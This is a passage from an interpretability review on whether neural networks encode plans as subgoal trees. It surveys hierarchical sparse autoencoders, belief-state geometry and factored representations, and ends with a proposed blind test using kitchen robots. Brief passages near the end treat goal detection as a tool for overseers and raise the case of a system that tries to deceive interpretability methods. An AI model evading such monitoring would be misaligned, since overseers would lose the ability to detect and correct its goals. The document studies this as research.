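The opposite can happen too. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses "absorption" for cases in which a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction, and calculates when this is cheaper for the autoencoder. Suppose each active feature costs λ, *k* children are active, and leaving out a child's own vector adds an error of α². Coding the children separately costs *k*λ, while coding only the parent costs λ + *k*α². The parent alone is cheaper when λ is above

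α²*k*/(*k* − 1).

The threshold is 2α² with two children and about 1.1α² with ten. The researcher's choice of penalty can therefore affect whether the actions appear separately or are merged into their subgoal.

Zhang tested a consequence of this formula on WordNet families in a small language model. Zhang fixed the statistic before testing it on unseen families, then compared the results with those for families with randomly assigned siblings. The predicted pattern held, and none of the 500 random assignments matched it. People searching for plans could also fix their statistic first, which would remove much of the freedom to find a tree by chance.

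### Building the tree into the autoencoder

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) give each general feature its own small autoencoder for more specific features. The small autoencoder runs only when the general feature is active, so a "corgi" feature can't be active without "dog". They trained the whole model on a billion activations from one layer of Gemma 2-2B.

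It reconstructed the activations better than an ordinary sparse autoencoder and had less absorption. It also used more similar features for the same sentence in different languages. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest features at the end of each sentence and scored the difference from 0 (identical sets) to 16 (no overlap). For English and French, the average was 8.4, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary autoencoder.

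These gains are evidence that a two-level hierarchy usefully describes Gemma's activations, but weaker evidence that Gemma itself has such a hierarchy, because the autoencoder would impose two levels on any data. The edges between general and specific features also vary in meaning. One general feature represents marriage and has "divorce" and "engagement" under it, while another represents the Bay Area and has "Stanford" under it. In these examples, the specific feature is neither a kind of the general one nor a step towards it as a goal.

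Another reason the design suits categories better than plans is that it allows only one specific feature to be active under each general one. This is reasonable for dogs, since a dog usually belongs to one breed. But an agent that plans to boil water has to fill the pot and turn on the stove, and this autoencoder could represent only one of those steps at a time.

Researchers usually count one feature as the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. Cao and colleagues found that unrelated features can meet this condition. In an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" qualified as the parent of a feature that responds to "Republican" and "Democrat", because it happened to be weakly active on those words. Another feature was active on 20 percent of all tokens and so qualified as the parent of many unrelated features. In our kitchen, a feature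 for being indoors would be active during all four actions, so it would qualify as their parent just as the dinner would.

To address this, they add a second condition, that the parent's and the child's vectors must both point towards the child's concept. They estimate the concept's direction with a probe. An autoencoder trained with this condition in mind found many more pairs that met both conditions than earlier designs did. But many of its features were never active, and some of its pairs still failed the second condition.

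Shared steps remain a problem for these methods. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) points out that three recent designs, including the two above, allow each feature at most one parent, and proposes an autoencoder that learns more general graphs. Such a graph could include a stove that serves both the water and the sauce. But there are far more possible graphs than trees, so a good fit by chance is even more likely.

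### Beliefs as a rival shape

A well-tested theory predicts a different geometry from the one we have assumed so far, in which a plan would look like a tree if we could find the right vectors. A network trained to predict a sequence needs to keep track of what it has learned about the process that produces the sequence. If that process has hidden states, the best summary is a belief state, a list of probabilities with one for each hidden state. The theory predicts that the network's activations are arranged like these lists.

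In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this on a process with three hidden states. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For this process, the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which activation, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

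In a second process, different beliefs often led to the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the decoded points matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The pattern was missing from the final layer and appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers, so searching one layer at a time can miss a structure. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that attention modifies the ideal pattern, so the expected shape also depends on the architecture.

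To apply this theory to someone watching our cook, let the hidden state be which of the four actions the cook is doing. An observer who is certain of the action has the belief (1,0,0,0) for the pot, (0,1,0,0) for the stove, and so on. These four points are all equally far apart, so they contain no information about the subgoals. If the observer sees steam and knows only that the cook is busy with the water, the belief is (½,½,0,0). With no information at all, it is (¼,¼,¼,¼). The step from (¼,¼,¼,¼) to (½,½,0,0) is at right angles to (¼,¼,¼,¼), as hierarchical orthogonality requires. But the apparent parent nodes come from what the observer is unsure about. If the observer couldn't tell whether the cook was at the pot or the tomatoes, the same geometry would group those two.

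Later work found belief geometry in ordinary language models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models long sequences of two or three letters from 40 artificial processes. Linear probes decoded the beliefs with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Inserting a different belief moved the model's predictions towards those it implied. This causal result is stronger than most of those for trees, but it still confirms a known structure, because the probes needed the correct beliefs as labels. Balcells and colleagues warn that linear regression can find structure that isn't there, and leave tests without labels to future work.

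### Parts without a hierarchy

Networks may also divide a problem into parts without arranging the parts in a tree. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five independent processes whose outputs were merged into single tokens. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained networks used about 10, with the processes in perpendicular subspaces.

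This layout can make a plan look very unlike a tree. Suppose a network represents progress on the water and progress on the sauce as steps of equal length at right angles. The four situations "nothing done", "water done", "sauce done" and "both done" are then the corners of a square. A square has the highest δ_rel possible in flat space, which is the worst score for tree-likeness, so a network could get that score even while keeping its two subgoals perfectly separate.

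Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this work to processes that influence each other, which they call agents. A network trained on the joint output of two agents kept its beliefs about them in separate subspaces. Replacing the belief about one agent moved the predictions about 98 percent of the way from no effect to the ideal result, though some other processes were harder to steer. They also proved that *any* process with two outputs can be described as two interacting agents, so we learn nothing about a network from the fact that such a description exists. The description becomes informative when it saves dimensions or when someone can change one part without changing the other, and the same standard would be sensible for trees.

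### Hopes and disappointments in the search for goals

Several people on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where AI safety researchers post informal work, have proposed looking for goals directly. *High-level interpretability* argues that an agent must select its actions by some criterion, whether it searches explicitly or relies on rules of thumb. An overseer who could detect this criterion might step in before the agent did something dangerous. John Wentworth suggested in 2022 that one might even "retarget the search" by finding where a system stores its goal and replacing it.

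Kaarel Hänni and collaborators proposed doing this without labels by writing down the relations a concept must satisfy and looking for features that satisfy them. If a network searches through its options, for instance, the value of the present situation should equal the value of the best option. For a subgoal tree, we could look for features that behave like "done", where a subgoal is done exactly when all its parts are. But other quantities can satisfy the same relations, as Hänni says about utilities. For example, "everything on the left side of the kitchen is done" also depends on its parts in this way.

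The best practical reason for optimism comes from Kobayashi and colleagues, whose second network learned, without labels, when an agent switches from one subgoal to the next. This partly solves the problem of unmarked nodes, at least for one level of subgoals. But during training, that network had access to the whole run, including the agent's later actions, which an overseer who wants to know the plan in advance can't see. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that networks hold candidate plans together with ratings of how good they are. The competing routes in Sokoban fit at least the first half of that guess.

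*Visualizing neural network planning* describes a decoder trained to reconstruct a picture of a network's input from its early activations. Applied to later activations, the decoder might show future situations that the network represents. This worked for the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, where the decoded pictures had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 with the true intermediate states. In a chess network, the decoder showed no consistent sign of valid future moves. The post suggests that networks plan in more abstract terms than the ones they use for their input, much as a person plans to "make breakfast" without picturing every object in the kitchen.

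*Searching for Goals* is more discouraging, because its agent had good reason to use subgoals. The agent played Craftax, a game that involves gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. Probes could predict its next goal from its activations, but probes on the raw observations did just as well, and steering with the probes' vectors didn't change what the agent pursued. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights with those from a retrained copy did change what it pursued. The post concludes that the agent has something like goal-dependent reflexes and no long-term plan that one could redirect. If so, a capable agent may have no subgoal tree in its activations.

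Even a method that works on such agents might fail under training pressure or against a system that tries to deceive it. *Trying to isolate objectives* says that a method should ideally withstand both. None of the geometric methods has passed such a test.

Automation may help, but a system that can try thousands of probes overnight will also find many trees by chance. Most of the effort would therefore have to go into finding how the plan develops and showing that the network uses it. The AI research teams that studied the Sokoban network for Du and Chung were worse at these tasks than at finding what probes could decode.

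### A blind test in one kitchen

Before anyone trusts these methods on an unknown plan, the methods should work on agents whose goals we chose. We can design a test of this around the dinner tree.

Robots learn to fill the pot, turn on the stove, chop the tomatoes and crush the garlic. The kitchen moves the objects before every run and offers the four actions in random order, so neither place nor timing gives away a grouping. In one run out of ten, a signal cancels two of the actions, and the robot should skip whichever of them it hasn't done yet. Three kinds of robot differ only in which actions are cancelled together:

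| Kind of robot | Actions cancelled together | Grouping we expect to find | If we switch off the pot's subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | Pot and stove, or tomatoes and garlic | Pot with stove | It skips the pot and the stove |
| Crossed | Pot and tomatoes, or stove and garlic | Pot with tomatoes | It skips the pot and the tomatoes |
| Flat | Any two, equally often | None | There is no such subgoal |

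Cancellations have to be rare because they also make the paired actions occur together slightly more often. The analysis uses only runs without cancellations, in which all three kinds of robot do the same things.

An analyst who doesn't know which robot is which then does the following:

1. For each robot, average the activations from just before each action. This gives four vectors, and since no two averages share a time step, nested averages can't produce the result.
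2. Add up the distances in each of the three possible pairings. The pairing with the smallest sum is the guess.
3. Calculate the ratio suggested earlier for sets of four points, which should be near 0 if there is a real branch.
4. Choose the layer and the cut-off for the ratio on one set of robots, and make the guesses on another.

If the analyst starts from the four actions, the 16,807 possible trees reduce to three pairings or no pairing. A random guess among the three pairings is right one time in three, so an analyst who guessed would be right for at least eight of ten dinner robots only about 0.3 percent of the time. The analyst should find the other pairing in the crossed robots and no pairing in the flat ones. The analyst should also find no pairing in untrained networks, in the raw observations, after shuffling the action labels, or in random vectors that are nearly equidistant.

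Researchers would then test for a causal effect. For a dinner robot, the average of the pot and stove vectors minus the average of the tomato and garlic vectors gives a candidate direction for the water. Researchers would replace the activation's component along this direction with its value from runs in which the water was cancelled. The robot should then skip the pot and the stove but still deal with the tomatoes and the garlic. An equally large change in a random direction shouldn't have this effect. Researchers should try several layers, because Kobayashi and colleagues could read subgoals up to the final layer but controlled them best from the middle of the network.

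The robots might behave perfectly and still fail the blind test. A robot could treat the four actions separately until a cancellation arrives, and only then work out which to skip. Ordinary runs would then contain no tree, and a method that reported one would be wrong.

If the method passes, researchers can make the test harder one step at a time. They could stop telling the analyst when each action begins, so that a sparse autoencoder or a network like the one Kobayashi and colleagues trained has to find the nodes. They could let both subgoals share the stove, or add a third level. In the hardest version, robots could reach the same goal through several sets of subgoals, and the analyst would have to identify a robot's chosen set before the robot moves.
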